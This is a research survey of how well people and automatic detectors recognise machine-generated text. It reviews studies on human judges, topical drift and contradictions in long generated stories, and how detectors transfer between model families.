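| Top-p: 0, 0.4, 1 | Stories | 1.48, 1.65, 2.50 |
| Top-p: 0, 0.4, 1 | News | 1.68, 1.79, 2.20 |
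| Extra training on recipes: without, with | Recipes | 2.00, 2.18 |

Players detected the small model's text more easily than the large model's, and untruncated text (a top-p of 1) more easily than text generated with a lower top-p, which agrees with Ippolito and colleagues' results. They did slightly better against a model with extra training on recipes, although that training was meant to make it more convincing. A second round found no clear difference between GPT-3 and GPT-2 XL, and GPT-3's recipes were if anything easier to detect. Dugan and colleagues mostly attribute this to the game, which shows players one sentence at a time and so gives them less context than readers of a whole text have.

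Genre made a small difference to players' scores. With the usual settings, they averaged 2.00 points on recipes, 1.79 on news and 1.65 on stories. A recipe starts with a list of ingredients, so a player can notice when a later step adds something that isn't on it, such as cream.

Practice helped only some players. One group received fixed course credit for half an hour of play. Another received a guide to typical machine errors and earned credit based on points. In the version Dugan and colleagues published in 2023, the correlation between rounds played and score was −0.05 for the first group and 0.53 for the second. Both groups saw the right answer after every round, so feedback alone doesn't explain the improvement. The second group also played about three times as many rounds per person, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the guide, the reward and the extra practice.

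Players who thought a sentence was generated could choose a reason from a menu. The table leaves out 75 reasons that players wrote themselves.

| Reason | Times given | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to the earlier sentences | 4,259 | 2.53 |
| Against common sense | 2,432 | 2.57 |
| Contradicts the earlier sentences | 1,606 | 2.53 |
| Generic or uninteresting | 1,546 | 1.92 |
| Bad grammar | 1,539 | 1.78 |
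| Contradicts what the player knows | 1,411 | 2.26 |
| Repetitive | 728 | 2.13 |
| Mixes up names or characters | 542 | 2.25 |

Irrelevance made up 30% of all the reasons players gave, and contradiction of earlier sentences another 11%. Players scored slightly higher when they named either of these than when they named most other reasons. With irrelevance, they scored only 0.2 points above the average of about 2.3 for all reasons. They scored below average when they named "generic", the reason closest to overly predictable wording, and lowest when they named grammar.

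One part of the experiment shows that a change of subject can be a weak cue for readers. In 100 rounds, the passage switched to a completely different news article, also written by a person. Dugan and colleagues expected these rounds to be trivial. Players gave irrelevance as their reason 60% of the time, but they averaged only 2.75 points out of five. News stories often move abruptly from one aspect of an event to another, so a reader who sees one odd sentence may well wait for the next before deciding. If readers often miss a complete change of subject, they probably miss gradual drift even more often.

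Generated news sentences had fewer names of people and places than human-written ones, as in the articles that Liu and colleagues used to test CoCo. Players also missed this difference, though a program could have counted it. The sentences they picked had about as many names as the rest.

### Mistaken rules of thumb

Readers who do no better than chance at spotting generated text may still be using evidence, if some of it misleads them. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) showed this in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*. In six experiments, 4,600 participants judged whether short self-descriptions were written by a person or generated by a model. The three main experiments used Airbnb host profiles of 30 to 60 words, with GPT-2 as the generator, and dating and freelance work profiles of 60 to 90 words, with a version of GPT-3. The researchers had fine-tuned both models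 on real profiles.

Participants' accuracy was between 50% and 52% in all three experiments. Half the participants in the dating experiment could earn a bonus for getting at least nine of twelve profiles right, and half of those in the work experiment learned after each answer whether it was correct. Neither group did better than the other participants in its experiment.

But participants agreed with each other slightly more often than random guessers would, so they must have shared some ideas about what machine writing looks like. Jakesch and colleagues therefore compared the features that made readers suspect a machine with the features that predicted actual machine authorship. For each feature, the table shows how the odds of being suspected and the odds of being machine-written changed for profiles with more of it.

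| Feature | Odds that readers suspected a machine | Odds that a machine wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | +11% | +23% |
| Repetition | +8% | +47% |
| Grammar problems | +5% | −15% |
| Rare pairs of words | +4% | −33% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |
| Contractions | −5% | +13% |
| First-person pronouns | −8% | No clear link |
| Words about family | −9% | No clear link |

Readers correctly treated nonsense and repetition as signs of machine-written text, though they gave repetition too little weight. They misread grammar, rare word pairs, long words and contractions, taking each as a sign of the wrong source. The mistake about rare word pairs is the most striking, because many detectors use the opposite rule.

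Jakesch and colleagues also asked 1,300 other people to mark profiles as nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without asking who had written them. They found 13.6% of the generated profiles nonsensical, against 9.6% of the human ones, and 12.7% repetitive, against 7.1%. A simple rule based on the nonsense and repetition marks identified the source correctly only 58.8% of the time. Readers could therefore see useful evidence, but when they judged authorship directly, their other ideas about generated text outweighed this evidence.

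Someone who knows which cues readers rely on can exploit them. In three further experiments, the researchers generated many profiles and kept those that a program predicted readers would judge to be human-written. Readers judged 65.7% of these profiles to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

### People who edit generated text

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found readers who were far better at this. The study used 300 non-fiction articles, mostly of 600 to 900 words. Half came from eight American newspapers, magazines and news agencies. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, generated the other half from the same titles. Readers worked in batches of 60. They judged whether each article was human-written or generated, rated their confidence and explained their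 decision in a paragraph.

Four of the first five readers in Russell and colleagues' study didn't use language models for writing. They caught 57% of the generated articles in the first batch but also wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, so they did barely better than guessing, though their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The fifth reader edited generated text every day and was almost always right. The researchers then found four more people with similar experience, and on the same batch these five experts caught 93% of the generated articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones.

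The majority vote of the five experts was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, an o1-pro piece about the search for a hidden planet. Two batches were designed to fool the experts. One contained GPT-4o articles paraphrased sentence by sentence, and the other contained articles by o1-pro, which had been told to avoid the clues the experts had listed. The vote was correct on every article in both batches, while Binoculars detected only 7% of the articles in the second.

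These five people are not typical of frequent users. To find the four extra experts, the researchers tested ten people with experience of editing generated text. Five passed a short trial with difficult articles, and four of those then scored at least 90% on the first batch. Their results on that batch therefore partly reflect selection, but the other 240 articles weren't used to choose them, and the vote was wrong on only one of those. General use of chatbots didn't guarantee accuracy either, since one of the four poor readers used them every day for work other than writing.

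The vote also hides the failures of one expert, who caught only 17% of the plain o1-pro articles and none of those written to avoid the clues, because this reader treated contractions and slang as signs of human writing. Averaged over all the articles, the five experts were right about 91% of the time. If five such readers erred independently, their majority would be wrong 0.6% of the time, or on about two articles in 300, so individual skill roughly accounts for the near-perfect vote. Voting helps unskilled readers little, since five independent readers who are each right 52% of the time have a majority that is right only 54% of the time.

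The table shows how often the experts mentioned each kind of clue when explaining why they judged an article human or generated. The last column describes what they associated with machines.

| Clue | Share of explanations | Sign of a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words such as "crucial" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | Predictable patterns, such as lists of exactly three |
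| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Few or no mistakes |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe writing without surprises or humour |
| Quotations | 22.3% | All speakers sound alike |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation, or irrelevant details |
| Formatting | 15.0% | Uniform headings and paragraph lengths |
| Conclusions | 13.1% | Tidy, optimistic summaries |
| Formality | 12.3% | No slang, contractions or filler words |
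| Names and titles | 11.7% | Stock names, and "Dr." for every expert |
| Tone | 9.3% | Always neutral or positive |
| Introductions | 7.3% | Generic or scenic openings |
| Factuality | 7.2% | Invented or inconsistent facts |
| Topics | 3.1% | Avoidance of dark or violent subjects |

A final category, for everything else, accounted for 2.6%. Incoherence has no category of its own. "Topics" covers which subjects a model avoids, not whether it loses track of one. The nearest category is "clarity", which includes irrelevant details, and "factuality" covers some contradictions. Russell and colleagues drew up the categories after reading some of the explanations, and GPT-4o then sorted the rest, so a few remarks about a wandering article could have been counted under "clarity". But if the experts had often seen articles change subject, the researchers would surely have made that a category. In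 the earlier game, irrelevance was the most common reason, but players chose from a fixed menu, so the comparison is loose.

Most of the experts' clues concerned wording and style, and paraphrasing did little to remove them. When explaining correct verdicts, the experts mentioned typical machine vocabulary for 70% of the plain GPT-4o articles and 88% of the paraphrased ones, perhaps because GPT-4o also did the paraphrasing. Some clues were very specific. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's, but only one of the five experts used names like these as a clue.

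### Readers in 2026

Untrained readers are still about as bad at recognising generated text as they were with GPT-3. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements of news texts and rated generated and human texts as almost equally likely to be human. This evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because about 98% of the texts were generated, which would leave only around 50 judgements of human writing for comparison. The six generators were also old, and the newest was GPT-4o.

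*Confidence without consensus?* reports a test in which clinicians judged whether abstracts of urology papers were written by people or by Claude, GPT or Gemini models. They suspected a machine in 49.3% of the generated abstracts and 37.6% of the human ones. That difference is real but too small to help much in judging a single abstract. The clinicians suspected Claude's abstracts only 40% of the time, almost as rarely as the human ones.

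Knowing a subject is evidently not enough to know how models write about it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a similar result, in which peer reviewers in human–computer interaction did no better than chance at identifying the source of abstracts in their own field.

Mehrotra (2026), in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, describes research in which people struggled to tell generated stories from human ones and often preferred the generated ones until they learned who had written them. Preferring a story is different from detecting its source, but the preference suggests that readers didn't find the generated stories incoherent.

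Evidence about skilled readers is more encouraging but much more limited. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), an informed reader judged 120 introductions to research papers, one at a time, without knowing how many were generated. The reader classified 108 of them (90%) correctly, mistaking six generated introductions for human-written ones and six human-written ones for generated. All the generated introductions came from Claude, whose abstracts had been the hardest for the clinicians. Because the study had only one such reader, it shows that high accuracy is possible but provides little evidence of how common it is.

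Two raters in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) also did well at spotting generated answers to an online survey. They disagreed with the researchers' automatic checks on 17 participants. The study attributes the raters' success mainly to the participants, who seem to have made little effort to hide their use of generated text.

An untrained reader in late 2026 should expect to do little better than guess, at least on short texts. A skilled reader can probably still be right about nine times in ten on an article or a paper's introduction. However, the largest set of expert judgements covers models from 2024, and newer models may have lost some of the habits that made those models recognisable. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that recent AI models, used as readers, can tell from a single text whether a person or an AI wrote it, so current output still contains evidence that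 a reader could in principle learn to use.

### Why is the gap so large?

Experienced readers have probably seen hundreds of texts whose origin they knew. Someone who edits ChatGPT's drafts, for example, knows that the model wrote them and can learn from each one how it writes. Untrained readers have to rely on a general idea of machines as cold, impersonal and bad at grammar. Both groups in Russell and colleagues' experiment paid attention to vocabulary, but the untrained readers suspected any fancy word, while the experts knew which words the models overused. The experts also knew that the models' grammar was better than people's, while the untrained readers expected it to be worse.

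Short training can't replace extensive practice. Clark and colleagues showed workers three practice texts, and Jakesch and colleagues gave participants feedback on twelve profiles. The players who improved at finding where a text switched from human to machine writing had played 148 rounds on average, with a guide and a reward.

Longer texts are also easier to identify, but only for readers who know what to look for. Suppose words that a model overuses appear at random, on average once every 200 words. A 60-word dating profile then has a 26% chance of containing at least one, and a 700-word article has a 97% chance. The untrained readers in Russell and colleagues' experiment could read the whole article and still did no better than chance.

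Improvements in the models have also widened the gap between readers who are familiar with machine writing and those who aren't. Anyone who understands a text can notice that it has wandered from ferries to garden shears, even if they have never read machine writing before. Recognising that a model overuses "crucial" takes more than one article. As models got better at staying on topic, readers lost a clue that anyone could use and were left with clues that take experience to recognise.

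That experience can be specific to one model. One of Russell and colleagues' experts had never used Claude and relied heavily on typical machine vocabulary. This reader caught 97% of GPT-4o's articles and wrongly flagged no human ones. In the batch with Claude's articles, the same reader caught 80% of the generated articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones.

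## What happens to topical drift as models get larger and better trained?

Larger language models write less nonsense within a paragraph than smaller ones, but the evidence that they also change the subject less is weaker than one might expect. Recent models can follow one plot for the length of a novel, at least when a program stores notes for them. Their long stories still contain mistakes, mostly contradictions in details such as a character's appearance or the date of a journey.

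### Errors in a single paragraph

Scarecrow, a project in which readers marked errors in generated text, compared the early models in most detail (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021, *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*). The researchers took the first sentences of news articles from January 2020 and had four models continue them for a paragraph. The models were the smallest and largest GPT-2 (117 million and 1.5 billion parameters), GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), and Grover, which has the same design and size as the largest GPT-2 but was trained on news articles. The researchers also included the real continuations of some articles.

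The readers were crowd workers who had passed a long training test. Ten of them read each paragraph without knowing its source, highlighted every problem and gave it one of ten labels. The project collected about 13,000 annotations of 1,300 paragraphs, with more than 41,000 marked passages. Dou and colleagues then measured what share of the text each label covered, comparing models at the same sampling settings (top-p 0.96, temperature 1 and no frequency penalty).

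The table shows how eight of the labels changed with model size. The other two, for jargon and for claims a reader would have to look up, were most common in human text. The table's last column gives the average number of marks on 50 GPT-3 paragraphs, each read by ten people.

| Label | Meaning | Change with model size | Marks on GPT-3 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-prompt | Unrelated to the opening sentence, or contradicts it | Stopped falling before GPT-3 | 167 |
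| Grammar and usage | Missing, extra or wrong words | Stopped falling before GPT-3 | 126 |
| Redundant | Repeats words or ideas | Rose in some larger models | 115 |
| Incoherent | Confusing in some other way | Fell | 97 |
| Self-contradiction | Conflicts with the model's own text | Rose in some larger models | 61 |
| Commonsense | Conflicts with everyday knowledge | Fell | 39 |
| Encyclopedic | A fact the reader knows is wrong | Fell | 14 |
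| Bad maths | Faulty sums or conversions | Stopped falling before GPT-3 | 9 |

"Incoherent" here means text that makes no sense, such as a sentence about cats breaking apart pieces of the brain. The label closest to topical drift is "off-prompt", and GPT-3 did no better on it than models with less than a hundredth of its parameters. In one example, which opens with a sentence about a rumoured Apple car, GPT-3 moves on to Apple's CarPlay software and the hiring of a designer from Burberry, and ends with "We know what you're thinking: Another Monday?"

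The off-prompt figures probably exaggerate how often GPT-3 drifted, because they include text that stayed on the subject but contradicted the opening sentence. GPT-3 also sometimes extended the opening instead of continuing the article. Given a question about whether the reader would prefer to be outdoors, it produced a string of further questions about working life. Readers also marked off-prompt more often than any other error in the human paragraphs, even though those came from the same article as the opening sentence.

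The smallest GPT-2 contradicted itself less than most or all of the larger models. Dou and colleagues suggest that its text was so confused that it rarely made a point clear enough to contradict. Some errors can therefore become more common as models improve.

The kind of repetition also changed. The smallest GPT-2 repeated individual words, as in "starting to start", while GPT-3 tended to stay on one idea and rephrase it. A practice passage on the *Scarecrow* project page, which may or may not be machine-generated, is an extreme example of repeating one idea. In it, police repeatedly suspend a search at 9 p.m. and resume it at 7 a.m., from Thursday to Sunday. The passage isn't good writing, even though it never drifts off topic.

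### How sampling changed GPT-3's errors

Sampling settings alone could make GPT-3 look worse than GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, or as good as a journalist. More randomness led to more off-prompt text and less repetition. When GPT-3 always took the most probable token, it repeated itself so much that errors covered more of its text than of GPT-2 XL's. The ranking reverses if errors are counted rather than measured by length, because a long loop is one mistake that covers many words. Readers made about 3.3 marks per paragraph on this GPT-3 text and 3.8 on GPT-2 XL's, including marks for jargon and unchecked claims.

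A full frequency penalty reduced GPT-3's errors at every setting that Dou and colleagues tried, and helped most where repetition had been worst. With the penalty, always taking the most probable token became the best setting, and readers marked as few errors in the output as in human text.

But many of the marks were wrong. One of the researchers reread 160 of them, half from the best GPT-3 text and half from human text, and set aside those caused by web formatting. The team weighted the results by how common each label was and estimated that 48% of the marks on GPT-3's text were real errors, compared with 9% on human text. If both had the same number of marks, GPT-3's text would have about five times as many real errors. The estimate uses only ten marks per label from each source, but the gap is large.

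*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports a simpler test with news articles of about 200 words. Readers identified 86% of articles correctly when the generated ones came from a deliberately bad model, but only about 52% when they came from the full GPT-3. Accuracy tended to fall towards 50% as models got larger. This test can't show which cue had faded, because readers could use any cue they noticed. Together with Scarecrow, it suggests that the generated text still had errors and most readers missed them.

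Trained readers also missed many of these errors. On average, a single Scarecrow annotator marked only 31% of the off-prompt text that the other nine marked between them, and only 9% of the self-contradictory text. Contradictions are harder to notice than a sudden change of subject because the reader has to remember the earlier statement.

Neither test provides much evidence about drift over several pages. Scarecrow's paragraphs were 80 to 145 tokens long, which is enough to show an abrupt change of subject or a very fast slide like the one in the ferry passage, but too short to show whether a character or the reason for a journey drops out of a story.

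### Stories of several thousand words

Newer tests use much longer texts and mostly count contradictions. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 21 systems 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as the judge, searched each story for 19 kinds of error, including changed names, impossible dates, forgotten skills and abandoned plot elements. It had to quote the conflicting passages. None of the 19 kinds is a plain change of subject, which fits Deng and colleagues' finding that models already handled topic fairly well by 2022.

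To compare stories of different lengths, the researchers calculated error density, the number of errors per 10,000 words. One error in an 8,000-word story gives a density of 1.25. The table shows some of the results, averaged over stories.

| System | Errors per 10,000 words | Average words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.11 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
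| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.53 | 4,949 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.54 | 6,237 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.54 | 3,724 | 0.15 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.67 | 13,393 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.45 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

The judge reported no errors in at least 91% of GPT-5's stories. The share that were actually error-free is probably lower, because the judge misses many errors. When the researchers planted 1,000 errors in 200 other stories, it found 55% of them, though 88% of its reports were correct.

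Several models also wrote far less than they were asked to. GPT-4o averaged 1,241 words, which leaves little room for a contradiction between distant passages, and dividing by length can't correct for that. *POLARIS* (2026) describes the same problem in small models. The Gemma 4 models lost the least coherence as the requested length rose, but one of them wrote only about a quarter of the requested length on the longest requests. Qwen3.5-9B stayed closer to the requested length, and its penalty for incoherence was 72% higher on requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words than on requests for 1,000 to 4,000.

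In *Lost in Stories*, the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to story length. Exposure bias should make errors grow faster than that. But the judge may have missed more errors in the longer stories, which would hide some of the growth.

The distance between a fact and its contradiction also suggests that the problem has shifted to longer stretches of text. On average, geographical contradictions came 31% of the story's length after the original fact, and contradictory dates 30%. In a 9,000-word story, 31% is about 2,800 words, several times what GPT-2 could process at once. Confusions of narrative perspective came much sooner, after about 5%.

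Li, Guo and colleagues also measured how uncertain two Qwen3 models were when they made these errors. For the smaller model, the average entropy of the next-token probabilities was 19% higher in passages with errors than in the whole text. For the larger model, it was 12% higher. Contradictions were therefore more common where the model had several plausible ways to continue, which is also where random sampling has the most influence.

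*ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted the same kinds of error with the same judge but required a minimum length, so a model couldn't do well by stopping early. The table gives the error density for stories that three models wrote without help. The numbers in brackets are approximate totals for 20 stories, calculated from these densities.

| Model | At least 3,000 words | At least 6,000 words | At least 12,000 words |
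|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.07 (10) | 0.64 (11) | 0.66 (16) |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.17 (1) | 0.41 (6) | 0.33 (8) |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0 (0) | 0.25 (3) | 0.08 (2) |

Density didn't rise steadily with length for any of the three, but with so few errors, the differences between neighbouring columns could easily be chance. GPT-5.4-nano's result at 12,000 words comes from two errors in about 250,000 words of fiction.

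### From a short story to a novel

The longest test, in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026), reaches 100,000 words, about the length of a novel. It used GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest models in any of these tests. Even when the target was 10,000 words, only 74% of Luna's first attempts and 21% of DeepSeek's came within 20% of it, so the researchers had the models write an outline first and then the longer stories one chapter at a time.

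They compared two ways of giving the model information about what had already happened. In the first, the model was given the outline and a summary of the story so far, which it rewrote after every chapter. In the second, called NstAgent, it received the outline and structured notes on each character's current state, important past events, and anything the plot still had to resolve, such as the explanation of a clue. The model updated individual entries after each chapter and could also search or reread earlier chapters.

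The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, probably couldn't list every contradiction in a novel-length story. In a trial, it reported only 2.5 times as many contradictions in 100,000-word stories as in the shortest ones, which were a fifth as long. Wan and Chen therefore counted only contradictions that appeared in roughly the last 10,000 words, but let the judge use the whole story as evidence. The table shows reported contradictions per 10,000 words, from 100 stories at each length (50 at the longest).

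| Model | Memory | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Notes | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Notes | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

Most of the increase came between 10,000 and 20,000 words. With structured notes, the last chapters of a novel had only slightly more contradictions than a story a tenth as long. The judge's ratings of writing quality also stayed at about 9 out of 10 regardless of length.

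Abandoned plot threads are the closest measure here of topical drift. The judge looked for them across the whole story, so its figures work out to about one per story for Luna at 10,000 words and about two at 100,000. The judge may well have missed some in the longer stories, but Luna clearly didn't abandon a plot thread every few pages.

The absolute numbers in the table are much less informative than the comparisons. Both teams tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash without any help on the same type of prompt, at fairly similar lengths. Counting each kind of error once per story, Wan and Chen report 6.2 errors per 10,000 words, while Li, Yang and colleagues report 1.3. The gap is probably due mainly to the judge and its instructions. Wan and Chen tested their judge by inserting 120 pairs of contradictory statements, up to about 101,000 words apart, and it detected all of them. But it also reported a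 contradiction of the type under test in 6 of 24 inserted pairs that were consistent. It therefore detects obvious contradictions well but reports too many others.

Repetition follows a similar pattern in generated books. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, had ten models, including GPT-5.1, write books that averaged between 20,500 and 88,100 words, depending on the model. Each model worked from an outline, the previous section and a running summary. All ten scored lower than 100 human books on a measure of self-repetition, but most of the generated books were shorter, and shorter books tended to score lower. The fairest comparison is with Gemini Pro, whose books were as long as the human ones and scored 9.9, against 10.3 for the human books. On a second measure, how much a text shrinks when compressed, eight of the ten models were slightly more repetitive than people.

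Ten human readers rated a sample of these books above 4 out of 5 for coherence. Shetty and colleagues describe this as a small-scale evaluation, so it can't show that the books are as coherent as published ones, but it does show that models have become much more coherent since GPT-2 wrote its cake recipe.

Novelists make continuity errors too, so contradictions are a useful cue only if generated stories contain more of them than human stories do. The main results of the three contradiction tests cover only generated stories, so they don't show whether this is the case. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes an experiment by Ilinykh and others which suggests that a gap in coherence remains. People and current models wrote stories for the same sequences of film images, and the human stories had the highest combined score on five measures of coherence, although the models came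 close on some of them. These measures reward things like keeping the same characters and using a wide range of connections between sentences, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a story left its subject.

Even if generated novels contain more contradictions, readers may not notice them. Two professional web novelists who looked for the 1,000 errors that Li, Guo and colleagues had planted found 17% of them, less than a third as many as the judge. The novelists were probably reading quickly, since they earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, but people who read for pleasure aren't looking for contradictions.

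### What made the difference?

Developers changed many things at once between GPT-2 and the models of 2026, so it is hard to say how much each one reduced topical drift. The evidence is most direct for memory and planning, because researchers have added and removed memory while keeping the model the same. The evidence for other causes is mostly indirect.

**Better use of earlier words.** A larger model can learn weaker patterns in its training text, including links between distant words, which should help it stay on a subject. Scarecrow partly supports this explanation by ruling out a longer context window as the reason GPT-3 produced less nonsense than GPT-2. The opening sentence and the paragraph together fitted easily into GPT-2's window. But GPT-3 also had different training data, which can also affect errors. Grover, which was trained on news, made fewer errors of sense and fact than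 the largest GPT-2, a model of the same size and design. These results don't show that larger models drift less because they use distant words better.

Newer models have much longer context windows than GPT-2, so they can process far more of their own text at once. In Wan and Chen's experiment with 10,000-word stories, a model that wrote the whole story in one pass had all its earlier text in context. Luna made 8.0 contradictions per 10,000 words this way, compared with 6.7 when it had only an outline and a summary. DeepSeek did about equally well with both methods. The outline may account for some of Luna's improvement, but having the full text in context didn't prevent contradictions.

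A model can also fail suddenly after a long stretch of normal writing. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) reproduces a story whose first 18 chapters read normally. Chapter 19 is a string of words with almost no grammar, beginning "Long-term effects rippling outward positively influenced neighboring townspeople". The paper links such failures to decaying attention, meaning that the model gives too little weight to important parts of its input. One remedy was to make section titles more probable at regular intervals, which let Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, complete a 40-day diary of nearly 6,000 tokens that it otherwise couldn't finish.

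**Post-training.** People who rate a model's answers presumably prefer organised ones, so training on their ratings should discourage rambling. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* gives some support for this, finding that post-training can replace truncation. Results for the small models in *POLARIS* also suggest that training for the task matters. The incoherence penalty of POLARIS-9B, which is trained to write long stories, rose by 31% between the shorter and longer requests, less than half the rise for Qwen3.5-9B. But POLARIS-9B also fell further short of the requested lengths, and shorter text is easier to keep coherent. Neither result isolates the effect of rewarding good organisation.

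A model that reasons first can decide how a story ends before it writes the opening. GPT-5 with reasoning had the fewest errors in *Lost in Stories*, but its developer had also improved much else. To measure the effect of reasoning, researchers would have to compare the same model with reasoning on and off, and none of the main comparisons in these story tests did so.

Wan and Chen had DeepSeek write 20,000-word stories using NstAgent, with and without some of its parts. The complete system produced 8.4 contradictions per 10,000 words. Without the structured notes, the rate rose to 9.4, with more timeline errors and abandoned threads. Without the ability to search, reread and correct earlier chapters, it rose to 9.8. The experiment shows that memory helps, but it doesn't test planning, because every version had an outline.

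Li, Yang and colleagues also found that memory helped. Their system, ConWriter, writes one scene at a time, checks it against a record of the story and repairs any sentence that conflicts with it. When ConWriter used DeepSeek to write stories of at least 3,000 words, they had 0.13 errors per 10,000 words. Removing the part of the memory that records new events raised this to 0.75. The stories written without that part were also nearly twice as long, so length may explain some of the difference.

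More planning doesn't always help. DOME is a system that revises its outline as it writes and stores facts in a network of linked entries. In Wan and Chen's test, models contradicted themselves more often with DOME than on their own. DeepSeek produced 16.8 contradictions per 10,000 words with DOME and 9.3 without it, although the researchers ran DOME on only 20 prompts because of its cost. Li, Yang and colleagues got mixed results from DOME and suggest that a loose system of plans and memory can introduce errors that a strong model would have avoided.

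## Do the cues carry over from one model family to another?

The cues carry over only in part. A detector that has learned from several model families can usually rank text from an unfamiliar family better than chance, but the threshold it learned is often wrong for the new text. Single cues are less dependable because some change direction between families. For example, compared with human writing, the similarity between neighbouring sentences varies more in text from one of Google's Gemini models and less in text from GPT-5.

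### Seven early families

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MAGE*, using models from 2023 or earlier. They collected ten kinds of human text, from Yelp reviews to scientific abstracts, and had 27 models from seven families write counterparts. They trained detectors on six families and tested them on the seventh, leaving out each family in turn.

Their best detector used Longformer, a network similar to RoBERTa that can process longer texts. Averaged over human and generated text, its accuracy was 90.5% when trained on every family and 86.6% on families it hadn't seen. It caught more than 95% of the text from five of the unseen families, but only 82% from Google's FLAN-T5 models and 78% from OpenAI's. It caught 83% of OpenAI text when the request was to continue a human opening, but 67% when the request named both a topic and a type of source, such as BBC news. A detector based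 on GLTR's word ranks did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.65 on unseen families.

Detection was less reliable on new kinds of writing than on text from new models. On kinds of text missing from its training data, Longformer wrongly flagged 62% of human texts. Its AUROC was still 0.93, so it ranked most texts correctly, but its threshold was in the wrong place. Li and colleagues reset the threshold using 0.1% of the texts of these kinds, which for Reddit opinions meant four examples. Longformer then wrongly flagged 17% of human texts and missed 19.5% of machine-written ones.

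They also compared how often human and generated texts used different types of names, parts of speech and phrases. The differences were clear for one model and one kind of writing, but shrank as more models and kinds of writing were included. The most general cue they found was perplexity, which was lower on average in generated text. That difference has since reversed for some models, such as GPT-OSS-20B.

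### Transition variance in newer models

Park and Kim provide the clearest case of a coherence measure that changes direction. In their four collections of mostly older generators, the average transition variance of generated text was 1.2 to 1.9 times that of human text. They then tested a detector trained on those collections on text from three newer models. Each model wrote 500 continuations from the first 30 tokens of human texts, and the researchers compared these with 500 human texts.

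The table shows the results. CoCo, the detector with a graph of names, had the same training data.

| Source | Average transition variance | Missed by Park and Kim's detector | Missed by CoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.0011 | | |
| GPT-5 | 0.0008 | 62% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Between human and Gemini | 20% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.0023 | 15% | 3% |

Park and Kim's detector wrongly flagged 0.7% of the human texts, while CoCo flagged 18%. On GPT-5, both were 68.85% accurate, but they made different mistakes.

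The researchers also report how far each model's variances lie from the human ones, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance *D*. To find it, take every possible cutoff, compare the shares of human and generated texts below it, and keep the largest difference. With equal numbers of human and generated texts, the best detector that uses only a cutoff on variance has an accuracy of

$$\frac{1+D}{2}$$

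For Gemini, *D* is 0.648, so the best cutoff would be right 82% of the time. For GPT-5, *D* is 0.239, so the best cutoff would be right 62% of the time. But the cutoff would have to flag high-variance texts for Gemini and low-variance texts for GPT-5, so a rule made for one would do worse than chance on the other.

Park and Kim conclude that their detector fails on GPT-5 because the detector learned to look for high variance. Adding GPT-5 text to the training data helped but didn't fully solve the problem. Their explanation is plausible but incomplete, because CoCo, which doesn't use transition variance, also missed far more of GPT-5's text than of the other two models'. GPT-5's wording may be further from that of the older generators.

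Several other trained detectors did even worse. SeqXGPT was 93% accurate on the older collections but 57 to 61% accurate on the three new models. DeTeCtive fell from 88% to between 52 and 57%. The two graph-based detectors carried over best in this test, which might mean that relations between sentences are a more reliable cue than wording. However, both also read the text through RoBERTa, so their advantage may not come from the graphs.

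### How much of this is really about coherence?

Transition variance seems to contribute little to Park and Kim's own detector. When they removed the feature based on it, accuracy on the older collections fell by 0.17 points, from 97.14% to 96.97%, which is less than the typical variation between repeated runs. They argue that the feature mainly prevents false positives, but the false positive rate rose by only 0.08 points without it, also well within the variation between runs.

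This isn't quite a fair test, because the feature is an adjusted version of the similarity between two sentences, and the detector still had the plain similarity as a separate input. Removing the plain similarity and keeping the adjusted version lowered performance by 0.22 points. Each can partly replace the other, so measuring what similarity adds would require removing both.

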